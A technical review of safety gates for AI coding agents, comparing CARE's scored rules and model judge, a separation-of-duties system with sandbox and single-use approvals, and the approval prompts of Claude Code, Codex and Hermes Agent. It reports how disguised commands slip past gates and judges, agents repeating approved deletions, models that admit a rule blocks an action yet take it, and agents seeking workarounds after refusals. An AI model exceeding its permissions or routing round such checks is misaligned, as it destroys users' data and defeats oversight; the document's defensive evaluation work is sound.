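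CARE decides on the score alone if it is below 0.15 or above 0.35. For scores in between, it denies the command immediately if one piece of evidence is strong enough by itself, such as a confident match with a catalogued pattern, a write to a protected system file, or a high meaning score in a high-risk class. It sends the remaining commands to a model judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B. The judge receives the command, its score and the rules it matched, and answers "SAFE" or "DANGEROUS". Its instructions are to pass only routine, reversible actions and to refuse when unsure.

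*CARE* works through the case of a developer who copies a finished build to another server with `rsync`, a file-copying program. The meaning score is 0.40 for a network transfer, and the pattern score is 0.75 because a rule covers copying between machines:

0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.345

The total is just below the threshold for denial, so the command goes to the judge, which correctly allows it. CARE can also run without the judge, in a static profile that refuses every command scoring 0.15 or more.

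### Scoring the build-cache command

For `rm -rf "/srv/shop/$CACHE_DIR"`, the path score is 0 because the path is in the workspace, and the structure score is 0 because this is one simple command. *CARE* does not give a meaning score for a recursive delete inside the workspace, so the calculation below uses two assumed values. It also assumes that no pattern matches.

```
If CARE treats the deletion as a local write:
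0.30 × 0.15 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.045    allow

If CARE treats it as destructive:
0.30 × 1.00 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.30     warn, then deny
```

In the second case, the meaning score alone turns the warning into a denial, so the model judge never receives the command.

The intended command, `rm -rf /srv/shop/build/cache`, gets the same score as the accident under either assumption, so CARE would either let the agent delete the project or stop it from clearing the cache. Knowing the value of `$CACHE_DIR` wouldn't help, because `/srv/shop` and `/srv/shop/build/cache` are both in the workspace and get a path score of 0. The path score protects system files and credentials, but it treats the whole project as safe, even though the project may contain the only copy of somebody's work.

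A developer could improve this by giving the top of the workspace and the source directory their own high path scores, but CARE would still need the variable's value to apply them. A simpler precaution for this accident is the shell option `set -u`, which makes the shell stop with an error when a command uses an unset variable. It requires no judgement about risk and doesn't interfere with the correct command.

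*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a similar gate and includes two test commands close to this example. The correct verdict is "allow" for deleting `./node_modules`, a folder of libraries that a programmer can download again, and "block" for deleting `/`, the root of the file system. The build-cache accident, in a folder that looks like an ordinary place to work, falls between these two easy cases.

The PocketOS deletion would probably have passed. `curl` counts as a network transfer, with a meaning score of 0.40, and the request named no sensitive file. If it also matched no pattern and nothing raised its meaning score, the total would have been 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, below the threshold for a warning.

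### What CARE cannot see

CARE does not receive the user's request, which sometimes determines whether a command is a mistake. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) contrasts an instruction to "prepare the directory for a clean run" with an explicit order to delete every file in it. An agent might respond to both with the same deletion. CARE would give the same verdict both times, although the deletion would go much too far in the first case and follow the order in the second.

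Vague requests like this do lead agents to delete files. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) groups harmless requests by how their wording led agents to cause damage. In 31 of them (35.6%), phrases such as "clean up" or "only the final version" led agents to delete or overwrite the originals. A gate could detect this mistake only if it had information about which files the user wanted to keep.

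CARE does not receive the plan either, so when it judges a deletion, it can't check that a planned backup ran. It keeps no memory of earlier commands, and its developers say that harm built up over several commands is outside its scope. The gate in *AgentTrust* does keep a session history and searches it for seven kinds of suspicious sequence, such as listing files, disabling a safeguard and then deleting in bulk.

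CARE also leaves out most of the environment. It can find where a link points, but it doesn't look for copies in Git or a backup, and it relies on other safeguards against changes made between the check and the execution.

### Results on 549 commands

CARE's main test used 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. Most of the dangerous ones come from Atomic Red Team, a public library of commands that imitate attackers, and most of the rest come from a set of attacks on coding agents. The safe ones come mainly from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands with descriptions in plain English. The developers kept closely related commands together when they divided the data, so that CARE was not tested on near copies of the commands used to tune it.

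| Gate | Dangerous commands caught | False denials | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 keyword patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Model judge alone | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE, static profile | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with its judge | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

CARE caught 167 of the dangerous commands and missed 53. It did better on both measures than the same model judging every command alone, and it was about 20 times faster. Granite Guardian caught more, but it refused nearly half of all safe commands, which makes it unworkable as a gate. The times were measured on a server with four powerful graphics processors. Even there, about one command in a hundred took CARE roughly 50 ms or longer, because of the calls to the judge.

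The judge contributed little in this test. Of the 117 commands that fell in the middle band, strong evidence settled 94, and the judge received the other 23. It confirmed 20 denials and released three harmless `rsync` commands. This reduced false denials from six to three, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The developers also switched off one check at a time in the static profile:

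| Check removed | Dangerous commands caught | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| Meaning | 42.27% | 1.82% |
| Path | 52.73% | 1.52% |
| Pattern | 60.91% | 0.30% |
| Structure | 73.18% | 1.82% |

The meaning of the command and its target matter most. But some of the drop may be arithmetic, because if the thresholds stay the same, removing a check can only lower a command's total, so fewer commands reach 0.15. Removing the patterns cut false denials from six to one, so most of these denials depended on a pattern.

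The lower threshold has an even larger effect. When the developers reduced it from 0.15 to 0.10, the static profile caught 96.82% of the dangerous commands but refused 23.10% of the safe ones. It caught 46 more dangerous commands than at 0.15 and wrongly refused 70 more safe ones. A threshold of 0.10 would stop the PocketOS request, which was estimated at 0.12. Raising the threshold to 0.20 reduced the share of dangerous commands caught to 65.00% and did not prevent any wrongful refusals.

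In these results, "dangerous" commands include those that read secrets, loosen file permissions or use up a machine's resources, as well as those that delete things. Only 26 of the 220 dangerous commands belong to the destructive family. CARE caught 23 of them (88.5%), but with so few commands, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 96%. The model judge alone caught 22, practically the same number. CARE did much worse on commands that reach outside the workspace, catching 50 of 80 (62.5%).

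None of the test's main sources of dangerous commands is made up of honest mistakes by agents, such as running a clean-up with an empty variable. The 88.5% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for obviously destructive commands from an attacker, but a weak guide to accidents like those at PocketOS and the Mythic Society.

### When dangerous commands are rare

Two in five test commands were dangerous. In ordinary work the proportion is far smaller, and this changes what a denial means. If p is the proportion of dangerous commands, d the proportion of them that the gate catches, and f its false-denial rate, then

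share of denials that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Then 10,000 commands include 10 dangerous ones and 9,990 safe ones. CARE would catch about 8 of the dangerous commands, but it would also refuse about 91 (0.91%) of the safe ones. A user would see roughly 99 denials, and only about one in 13 would be correct.

| Dangerous commands | Caught per 10,000 | Missed | False denials | Denials that are correct |
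|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 91 | 8% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 23 | 7 | 91 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |

The model judge alone would produce about 1,120 false denials at the lowest of these rates and catch about 7 dangerous commands.

The middle row has some basis in real data. Notaro and colleagues found that about 0.3% of the operators' commands at Huawei would irreversibly damage a system and should never run. Another 20% could cause irreversible changes and required extra privileges. A gate that held all of those for approval would interrupt an operator once every five commands on average. Coding agents have a different mix of tasks, so neither figure applies to them directly.

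CARE's false-denial rate is uncertain because it comes from three commands out of 329. The true rate for similar commands could plausibly lie between 0.3% and 2.7%. On other sets of safe commands, which deliberately included some that look dangerous, CARE refused 8.13% to 13.04% of them. An agent that often cleans up files would probably run more safe commands that look dangerous than the main test contained.

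The chance of a false denial also grows with the number of commands in a task. At 0.91% per command, an agent that runs 50 commands has about a 37% chance of at least one false denial, assuming the denials are independent. The agent may then find another way to finish the job, or it may waste several turns and give up.

The developers measured this on 300 ordinary shell tasks, such as counting the different browsers in a web server's log. An agent had up to five turns for each task and could try again after a denial. It completed 65.33% of the tasks without a gate and the same share with CARE, which issued only four denials. The static profile lowered completion by one percentage point. The model judge alone issued 176 denials and reduced completion to 57.67%, a loss of 23 tasks. The loss was similar when the agent had only one attempt, so the extra turns didn't recover the lost tasks.

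This is good evidence that CARE doesn't interfere with searching and counting, but it is little evidence about tasks that require deleting files, where a cautious gate is most likely to hinder the work.

### Fixed rules and model judges

Fixed rules did better than a model judge in the main test, but the test may exaggerate their advantage. Atomic Red Team labels its commands by MITRE technique, and 92 of CARE's 139 patterns come from the MITRE catalogue. The developers separated related commands when they divided the data, but they acknowledge that some overlap between sources may remain. On a collection of published exploits, CARE had an F1 score of 66.33, while the 22 keyword patterns scored 81.52. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines catches and false alarms.

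The model judge alone also did best against disguised commands, catching 98.4% of 250 dangerous ones, compared with 90.8% for CARE and 39.2% for the keyword patterns. But it refused 25.2% of the accompanying safe commands, compared with 11.6% for CARE.

The follow-up *AgentTrust* paper (Yang, 2026) makes a stronger case for model judges. Yang tested 189 actions, more than half of them attacks or commands whose safety depends on their purpose. The fixed rules judged 48.1% of the actions correctly, while three strong model judges, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. Yang then wrote more rules using separate examples of the same kinds of threat, but the rules' accuracy rose only to 56% overall and didn't improve for database commands.

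Yang explains that some harmful and harmless commands have exactly the same text. A command that displays a stored password may be part of a repair or a theft, so no rule based only on the text can separate the two cases. The same limit applies to a language model given only the text. Yang's judge can do better because it also receives a description of the action and other context. CARE's judge receives the command, its score and the matched rules, which don't show whether the user wanted to clear the build cache or delete the whole project.

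The size of Yang's gap is uncertain because the same person built the rules and the judge system and reported the results. On 630 commands closer to those the rules were written for, the rules alone were right 95.4% of the time. It seems safe to conclude that fixed rules work well on familiar dangers and less well on unfamiliar ones, and that a capable model with enough context loses less accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

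Another option is a classifier trained on an organisation's own commands. Notaro and colleagues trained a small language model on operators' commands at Huawei. It caught 91.6% of the risky and forbidden commands, and 97.2% of its alarms were correct. The training labels came from an existing rule system, with corrections by experts, so the model partly learned to imitate those rules. Such a classifier would need new training data for a different workplace.

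How a gate combines rules with a judge matters as much as how accurate each one is. In CARE, the judge can only release commands that the static profile would have refused. It can reduce false denials but can't catch a dangerous command that scored below 0.15, so adding it left CARE's catch rate at 75.91%. Yang also tested the opposite arrangement, where the judge can only make the rules' verdict stricter, and only when it is confident. On the 630 commands, this reduced the share of dangerous commands missed from 6.1% to 0.9% without adding false alarms. The confidence requirement was important, since false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0% in the earlier version of the system, where the judge reviewed every action the rules hadn't blocked and could make the verdict stricter regardless of its confidence.

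CARE's container test showed what can happen when a judge can overrule a refusal. The developers used Qwen3-Coder-30B to write 600 commands from prompts describing attacks. They put each command through the gates and ran those that passed in a Docker container, where damage didn't matter.

| Gate | Commands that passed and ran successfully |
|---|---|
| None | 74.83% |
| CARE with its judge | 52.50% |
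| Model judge alone | 51.33% |
| CARE, static profile | 37.33% |
| Granite Guardian | 26.33% |

The developers call this figure realised harm, although it counts commands that ran without an error and doesn't measure how much damage they did. The static profile halved it. Adding the judge let 91 more harmful commands through, although the judge had released none in the main test. Granite Guardian had the lowest figure because it refused 71.83% of everything in this test.

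The developers suspect that the judge was lenient because the same model had written the commands. If so, this is the problem separation of duties is meant to prevent. An agent that runs on one company's model could use another company's model as its judge, but *CARE* did not test whether this helps.

The static profile is safer for commands that delete things, because a false denial leads to a retry or a question to the user, while a missed dangerous command may destroy data. A judge that can only make the verdict stricter would add protection, but it would have to check every command the rules allow. In CARE's tests, a call to the judge took around 50 ms, which is tolerable for an agent that spends several seconds composing each step.

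## Separate planner, gate, executor and auditor: a test on 313 cases

CARE reads a command's text and relies on other safeguards to handle later changes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a gate in a larger system that also has a separate planner, executor and auditor. The tests add protections in stages, which gives a rough idea of how much each one stops.

Jing, an independent researcher in Yangzhou, China, built the system, wrote the test cases and ran everything on one Windows computer. The preprint has not passed peer review. The system applies separation of duties to agents and takes its name from the Three Departments of imperial China, where one office drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. Guerin and Guerin follow a similar principle in KAIJU, where no single party, including the model, controls more than one of the gate's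 tests.

### One action, four roles

Suppose the agent wants to clear the build cache. The planner drafts the action and submits it either as a shell command or as a structured action, which must give full paths. The gate is ordinary code with a policy of 17 rules, and it returns one of three verdicts:

- Allow: the executor may run the action immediately.
- Ask: a person must approve the action on the spot. If nobody answers before a fixed deadline, the system records a denial.
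- Deny: the executor must not run the action unless somebody explicitly overrides the verdict.

The executor holds the privileges and checks the approval again before it runs anything. The auditor reads the system's ledger on a schedule and reports unresolved items. It works after the fact, so it can't prevent a deletion.

Jing assumes that the agent itself is the attacker, perhaps after a prompt injection, so the gate, its policy and the ledger are stored where the agent cannot write. Separation of duties among agents has a known weakness, because one agent can approve another's request. Using code as the gate avoids this too. However, the tests did not cover several agents working together against the gate.

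An approval in this system applies to the exact bytes of one file and is valid once. If the planner has written a script to clear the cache, the sequence is:

```
Planner    saves clear-cache.sh and asks to run it
Gate       records the file's digest, 7c1e...; verdict: ask
Person     approves
Executor   digest is still 7c1e... and the approval is unused
           ->  mark the approval as used and run the script
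Auditor    later checks that the ledger has every step
```

A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the digest, so if anyone edits `clear-cache.sh` after the approval, the executor refuses to run it. It also refuses if the agent tries to reuse the approval the next day. *L3M* (2026) describes a system with the same rule, in which the gate's approval specifies the exact bytes and no party both writes and runs them.

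However, the digest doesn't cover variables' values, so a script that uses `$CACHE_DIR` would still pass if the variable had lost its value since approval. A structured action avoids this because it states the full path.

### The cases and how Jing counted them

| Group | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 | Editing files in the workspace, read-only queries |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Deleting protected files, changing privileges |
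| Disguised dangerous operations | 122 | Forbidden actions written so as to get past a gate |
| Attacks on an approval | 31 | Changing a file after approval, reusing an approval |
| Broken setup | 32 | A missing policy file, a ledger that cannot be written |

For each case, Jing wrote down the verdict that a security policy should give. The cases were final before any version of the system ran on them. Five of the disguised operations turned out not to run on Windows under any conditions, so the main results use the other 117.

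The eight variants range from direct execution with no gate to the complete system inside a sandbox. Most steps from one variant to the next change several things at once. Only the executor's second check of the file's bytes and the sandbox are added on their own, so the evidence about cause and effect is strongest for those two protections.

In all the main figures, Jing counts an "ask" verdict as if the action had run, which represents an agent that approves its own requests with no person involved. This is a cautious assumption for estimating how many attacks succeed, because fewer would succeed if a careful person answered. It also makes the system look less disruptive than it is, because a harmless action held for approval counts as completed.

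### How much each layer stopped

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | 95% interval | Openly dangerous operations permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 94.0–99.5% | 100% |
| Gate on the command's text | 43.6% | 35.0–52.6% | 31.1% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% | 29.7% |
| With a second check of the bytes | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% | 29.7% |
| With the sandbox as well | 7.7% | 4.1–14.0% | 23.0% |

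Of the 117 attacks, 115 succeeded with direct execution and nine with every component switched on. The gate on the command's text stopped 64, the rest of the architecture stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 more. The final drop in the attack success rate, from 30.8% to 7.7%, was therefore due to the sandbox, not the division into four roles. Jing says this too, and warns that reporting only the final figure would credit the architecture with attacks the sandbox stopped.

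The order of the steps affects these shares. The sandbox came last, so it could only stop attacks that had already passed the gate. If it had come first, it would probably have stopped some of the 64 as well.

The table's last column is arguably more relevant to irreversible actions, because an agent that makes an honest mistake doesn't disguise its command. The complete system still permitted 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations (23.0%). Some of these may have received the verdict "ask", in which case a person could have stopped them. But moving from the simple text gate to the full architecture only reduced the number from 23 to 22, so most of the added complexity didn't help against undisguised dangers.

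One variant accepted only structured actions. Four of 18 disguised attacks succeeded against it (22.2%). The confidence interval, 9.0% to 45.2%, includes the attack success rates for the full architecture (30.8%) and the text gate (43.6%). Jing presents structured actions as one of the design's two central choices, but the test had too few suitable cases to show how much they help.

### The sandbox, modelled and real

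The 7.7% is partly a prediction, because Jing evaluated the complete system using a set of rules for how the sandbox should behave, rather than running every case inside it. A separate experiment actually ran 94 of the disguised commands against a copy of the installation. The sandbox and its approval step refused 61, and 5 ran and had an effect. The other 28 could not be used to judge the sandbox, for instance because the agent itself refused or the command ran but did nothing. Excluding those 28, 5 of 66 commands had an effect, or 7.6%.

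The closeness of 7.6% and 7.7% is mostly a coincidence, because the two figures cover different sets of commands. On the same 66 commands, the model predicts 3.0%. Across all 94, the model's predictions matched the real sandbox's results for 89.4% of commands, but none of the five commands it predicted would get through did, and five others did. Predicting that nothing would get through would have been right for 89 of the 94 commands, or 94.7%. The model's overall rate may be about right, but a developer can't use it to predict which commands will get through.

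Three of the five commands that had an effect deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox lets the agent write. This is the same limit as in the build-cache example. Another result was unclear because the agent had created temporary files of its own. Only one of the 66 clearly escaped the sandbox.

The best evidence for the sandbox comes from running the same commands with it on and off. Jing excluded six commands in advance because they could have damaged the live installation, which left 88 pairs of runs. In 45 pairs (51.1%), the command ran without the sandbox and failed with it. No command did the opposite. If the sandbox made no difference, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 45 going the same way would be

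2 × (1/2)⁴⁵ ≈ 0.00000000000006

so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, the switch changed more than the sandbox. With it on, any request for wider access failed automatically, and with it off, the agent needed no approval at all. The approval step accounted for only four refusals in the run of 94 commands, so the sandbox itself probably explains most of the 45.

These commands were all written to defeat a gate, so the 51.1% doesn't predict how many ordinary mistakes a sandbox would catch.

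### Checking the bytes again

Having the executor check the file again made no difference against the disguised attacks, but it helped much more against attacks on an approval. The system blocked 19 of the 31 approval attacks (61.3%) without the check and 28 (90.3%) with it. Some of these attacks reuse or forge an approval instead of altering a file, so neither figure measures only how well the system blocks altered files.

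In a live test, Jing put a decoy file in place and tried seven ways of changing something after approval. Two of the seven deleted the decoy before the system began checking the bytes, and none did afterwards. The test is small, but it shows the effect on commands that actually ran.

Checking at the last moment seems more reliable than asking the agent to be careful. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study of agents that act on outdated information. Rewriting the prompts, monitoring for changes and combining tool calls reduced such errors from 12% to 8% of runs. The tasks differed from Jing's, so the sizes of the improvements aren't comparable, but a deterministic check has the advantage that the agent cannot forget it.

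### Why a single-use approval may not be enough

Single-use approvals stop an agent from reusing an old approval, but they don't necessarily stop it from getting a new one for an action it has already taken. Suppose a person approves clearing the cache, the executor clears it, and the confirmation message gets lost. Without that confirmation, the agent proposes the deletion again. If the gate tracks only approvals, it may issue a new one based on the same human decision, and the second deletion could remove a file that a colleague has since put in the cache folder.

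*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of models on 10,152 tasks in which the outcome of a high-risk action was uncertain. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58.0% when the confirmation had been lost and 24.0% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Ordinary single-use approvals always prevented reuse of the old approval, but the system issued a new one for every repeated request.

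Their remedy is a permanent record of the action, the person's decision and the number of times, b, that the action may run. The record has to ensure that

actions that take effect ≤ actions started ≤ approvals issued ≤ b

For an ordinary approval, b is 1. When the agent repeats the request, the system finds the existing record instead of creating a new approval. The first inequality also depends on the tool that carries out the action. If the connection fails partway, the executor must retry with the same reference number, and the tool must recognise that number and not repeat the work. With both parts in place, Xu and colleagues found no duplicate effects in their tests, and the record-keeping took less than a millisecond on average.

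Jing tested the reuse of an old approval but not a repeated request. If a deletion with the verdict "ask" were requested again, Jing's system would presumably send it to a person again, and that person would have to notice the repeat.

However, an approval record cannot correct a wrong label. When Xu and colleagues deliberately marked state-changing tools as read-only, 97.1% of their 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action. This result measures the weakness in the Command Gate theorem, which guarantees only that the system follows its policy.

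### Refusals of harmless work

With the sandbox on, the system refused 11 of the 54 normal tasks (20.4%). Jing reviewed the refusals and found that five were errors in the sandbox model, which had treated reading a file as writing to it. The real sandbox does not refuse these tasks. Counting only the other six gives a corrected refusal rate of 11.1% (interval 5.2% to 22.2%). Removing the five is reasonable, but Jing built the model, found the errors and made the correction.

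The gate refused none of the 54 tasks. All six refusals came from the sandbox, and Jing traces them to a mismatch between the two lists of permitted folders. The gate permits work in the workspace and a temporary area, while the sandbox permits writing only in the folder where the session started. An action can therefore pass the gate and still fail when the executor runs it. A developer could fix part of this by making the lists match, although widening the sandbox would expose more files to a bad command.

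Bhattarai and Vu suggested that a good gate should wrongly block less than 5% of harmless actions. The complete system misses that target. The gate alone meets it on these cases, but 54 tasks are too few to be sure.

Neither rate includes questions to the user. The counting rule treats a question as a completed action, so a gate could ask about every harmless task and still have a false-denial rate of zero. Anyone deciding whether to use such a system would want to know how often it interrupts the user, but the main results don't include that figure.

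### Four defects that the tests exposed

The benchmark found four errors in the software, none of which Jing had noticed when reviewing the design:

- An undefined variable made two kinds of structured action fail every time. The code treated the failure as a denial, so a broken feature looked like a strict one.
- The ledger lost records when several processes wrote to it at once.
- An approval covered the description of an action but not the file to be run, so somebody could replace the file after approval.
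- An approval remained valid after use. At that stage the system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse one, and it blocked all of them once approvals could be used only once.

The undefined variable would have improved the gate's score on a test that counts only blocked attacks, since an operation that never works can't do harm. A test can catch this defect only if it also checks that permitted actions run. The reusable approval was equally hard to spot, because the ledger showed a normal verdict each time. Jing exposed it by presenting a used approval a second time.

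During the first attempt to test without the sandbox, two commands reached the live installation and deleted a protected file, even though Jing had a copied installation to work in. A check that ran after every case detected the change, and Jing restored an identical copy of the file. The six excluded commands were excluded after this accident.

A test can also stop working without anyone noticing. The broken-setup cases check whether the system "fails closed", meaning it refuses to act when part of it is missing or damaged. The rate at which it did so fell from 87.5% to 81.2% after a code change, although the system had not become less safe. One of the deliberate faults no longer took effect, so the system was running normally in cases where it should have been broken. After Jing repaired the test, the rate returned to 87.5%, which means the system still did not fail closed in about one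 broken setup in eight.

Jing fixed defects in the system after seeing how it handled the cases, which improved the software but made the final scores less informative. The main results come from the fourth version of the system and the seventh revision of its policy. Jing never changed the cases to suit the system. Still, new cases from someone else would be a fairer test, and might well reveal a fifth defect.

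### Models told to seek approval

A simpler alternative is to tell the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, then asked each to decide what to do in 150 of the cases, five times per case. When the operation was openly dangerous, the models permitted it in 349 of 447 interpretable answers (78.1%). When it was disguised, they permitted it in 94.7%.

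The table uses each model's most common decision for every case:

| System | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Jing's system with the sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

Jing counted a model's request for approval as permission to act, so the figures describe what would happen if every request were approved. The 78.1% therefore doesn't show that the models ignored the instruction nearly four times out of five, because a model that asked for approval had done what it was told. GPT-6 Astra never refused anything, but it asked for approval in 32.7% of all its answers. DeepSeek asked in 62.7% of its answers about harmless tasks, and the table still shows it completing every one.

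Jing applies the same rule to the gate, so the comparison is consistent in that respect. But it is less fair in that the system in the last row has a sandbox and the models do not, although a developer could easily put a sandbox around an agent that relies on its prompt. It is fairer to compare the models' 89.8% to 100% with the gate without a sandbox, which permitted 30.8% to 43.6% of the disguised attacks. The samples differ, so even this comparison is approximate, but the gap is large enough that a real difference seems likely.

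How much a human would improve the models' results depends on who answers. Jing did not include any people, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) did. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) with an ordinary approval prompt, and 29 (24.2%) with a display that explained the consequences. An "ask" verdict therefore stops many more unsafe requests than permission does, but far fewer than a refusal.

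The models were also inconsistent. Jing set their temperature to 0, which should make a model choose its most likely answer each time, but all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A developer who tried a dangerous command once and saw the model ask for approval could easily be wrong to conclude that the instruction worked. The gate is deterministic, so it gives the same answer each time, and it makes no model calls. The models cost an average of $0.22 per decision, and the most expensive cost roughly 400 times as much as the cheapest.

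*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) also reports inconsistent answers, in a test independent of Jing's. Ten models judged 156 short scenarios about when an agent should ask before acting, five times each. Depending on the model, 52.6% to 93.6% of scenarios got the same answer all five times. When a scenario changed from a reversible action to an irreversible one, such as from moving a file to the trash to deleting it permanently, the models chose to act less often, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points.

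A model's judgment of a proposed action does not reliably predict what it will do with tools. Every model in Pochampally's test asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when carrying out the task. The judging and acting tests differ in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found a similar split in three smaller models, which could correctly judge that a rule blocked an action and still prefer to take it. The models in Jing's test only judged proposed actions, so they might have asked even less often with real tools.

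But clearer instructions help a great deal. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case, they made the right decision 97.3% to 100% of the time. Jing's instruction left each model to decide what counted as dangerous, and a precise rule, such as "ask before deleting any volume", would probably have worked better. However, Pochampally's cases contained no attacks, and written rules did not stop the PocketOS agent.

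### No test of the planner

All 313 cases begin with an already proposed action. None of the variants removes the planner or replaces it with a single loop, so the results measure the gate, the executor's checks and the sandbox. If a ReAct agent with no plan proposed the same deletion, the gate would give the same verdict.

A separate planner might still lead to fewer dangerous proposals, or give a reviewer more context for an "ask". To find out, somebody would have to run an agent on the same clean-up tasks with and without a planner and count the harmful actions it proposed. The planning study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues comes closest, but none of its tasks involved deleting anything.

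## Approval prompts in coding agents

Popular coding agents come with a built-in gate. When an agent proposes an action that the tool's settings don't allow outright, the tool can prompt the user to approve or reject it. Since spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also given users the option to let a second model make these decisions.

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes Agent, an assistant from the company Nous Research that runs in a terminal or a messaging app, all work this way, but they check different things:

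| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, default settings | Hermes Agent, smart mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | Most actions other than reading, or editing files in the project | An action that needs to leave the sandbox | A command that matches a list of dangerous patterns |
| Who decides | Fixed rules, then a model | The user, or a reviewer model if the user prefers | A model, which passes doubtful cases to the user |
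| Planning | A mode of the same agent | A read-only mode of the same agent | No planning mode among the approval settings |

### What triggers a check

Anthropic's *permission modes* describes several modes for Claude Code. Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. A looser mode accepts file edits and common file commands, including `rm`, inside the project folder, and another skips nearly every check. Users can add rules to allow, refuse or ask about particular commands. In auto mode, a model called the classifier replaces most prompts. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 and later did the same for other plans.

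In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's rules first. It then allows reads and ordinary edits inside the project and sends most other actions to the classifier. It suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one allowing every Python command, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier.

By default the classifier blocks force-pushes, `terraform destroy` and the irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session. Claude Code also checks Git for uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. Unlike CARE, the classifier therefore gets some information about whether a loss would be recoverable.

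The rule that blocks `rm -rf` with an unknown variable allows the command if the agent writes out the full path. In the build-cache example, the agent would have to look up `$CACHE_DIR` to do that, and would probably discover that the variable was empty.

Deleting the most important folders, such as the home directory or the project folder, triggers a separate check, even if the user has allowed `rm`. Anthropic warns that this check catches only `rm` and `rmdir` commands, and misses some of those.

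By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can write only to its workspace and temporary folders and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI describes three common approval policies. Codex asks before going beyond the sandbox under `on-request`, and before running any command outside a trusted set under `untrusted`. Under `never`, it doesn't ask at all, though the sandbox can stay on.

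With the default settings, a request to delete a cloud database would trigger a check because it needs the network. The build-cache accident would not trigger one, because the whole project is in the workspace. However, Codex makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, so the accident would destroy the working files but leave the local Git history. The user could restore everything except work that Git had never recorded.

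Hermes compares each command with a list of patterns. According to Nous Research's *Security*, the list includes recursive deletes, `DROP TABLE`, and a `DELETE` query that doesn't specify which rows to remove. The intended cache deletion and the accidental one both match. PocketOS's `curl` request matches nothing on the list. Hermes also refuses a few catastrophic commands, such as wiping the root of the file system, even if the user has switched approvals off.

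Hermes skips the pattern check when the agent runs in a container, because Nous Research considers the container the boundary. That makes sense only if the container can't reach a production database or the host machine's files.

### Who decides

Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the explanations are removed because the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Removing the results keeps out most injected text, but it also prevents the classifier from telling whether the agent looked up the identifier of a job it is trying to delete or made it up.

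Codex's optional reviewer gets more information. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as a second Codex agent that receives a short transcript, including tool results, and can run read-only checks, although it rarely does. It could in principle find out which environment a volume belongs to, but text that misleads the main agent may also reach the reviewer. Codex 0.147.0, released in August, added a command-line option to turn on the reviewer without editing the configuration file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

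In Hermes's default smart mode, a second model approves low-risk commands, refuses clearly dangerous ones and sends the rest to the user. In manual mode, the user approves or refuses each command that matches a pattern.

When a model decides whether to approve an action, it is separate from the agent that proposed the action, though the two may share blind spots if the same company trained both.

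The user's words also affect the decision. If a user tells Claude Code "you can force-push", the classifier still blocks the push because Anthropic requires the user to name the branch. An instruction such as "don't push" makes the classifier block pushes it would normally allow. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which may remove the instruction, so a user who needs certainty has to write a rule in the settings.

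KAIJU hides refusals from its model, but Claude Code and Codex both tell the agent about them and encourage it to find a safer way. Codex also tells the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex ends the agent's turn after three in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

### When nobody answers

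Hermes refuses a command if nobody replies to the approval prompt within 300 seconds. In scheduled jobs, single-query sessions and most jobs that another program starts, nobody is available to reply, so Hermes refuses immediately unless the owner has changed the setting or approved that kind of command earlier.

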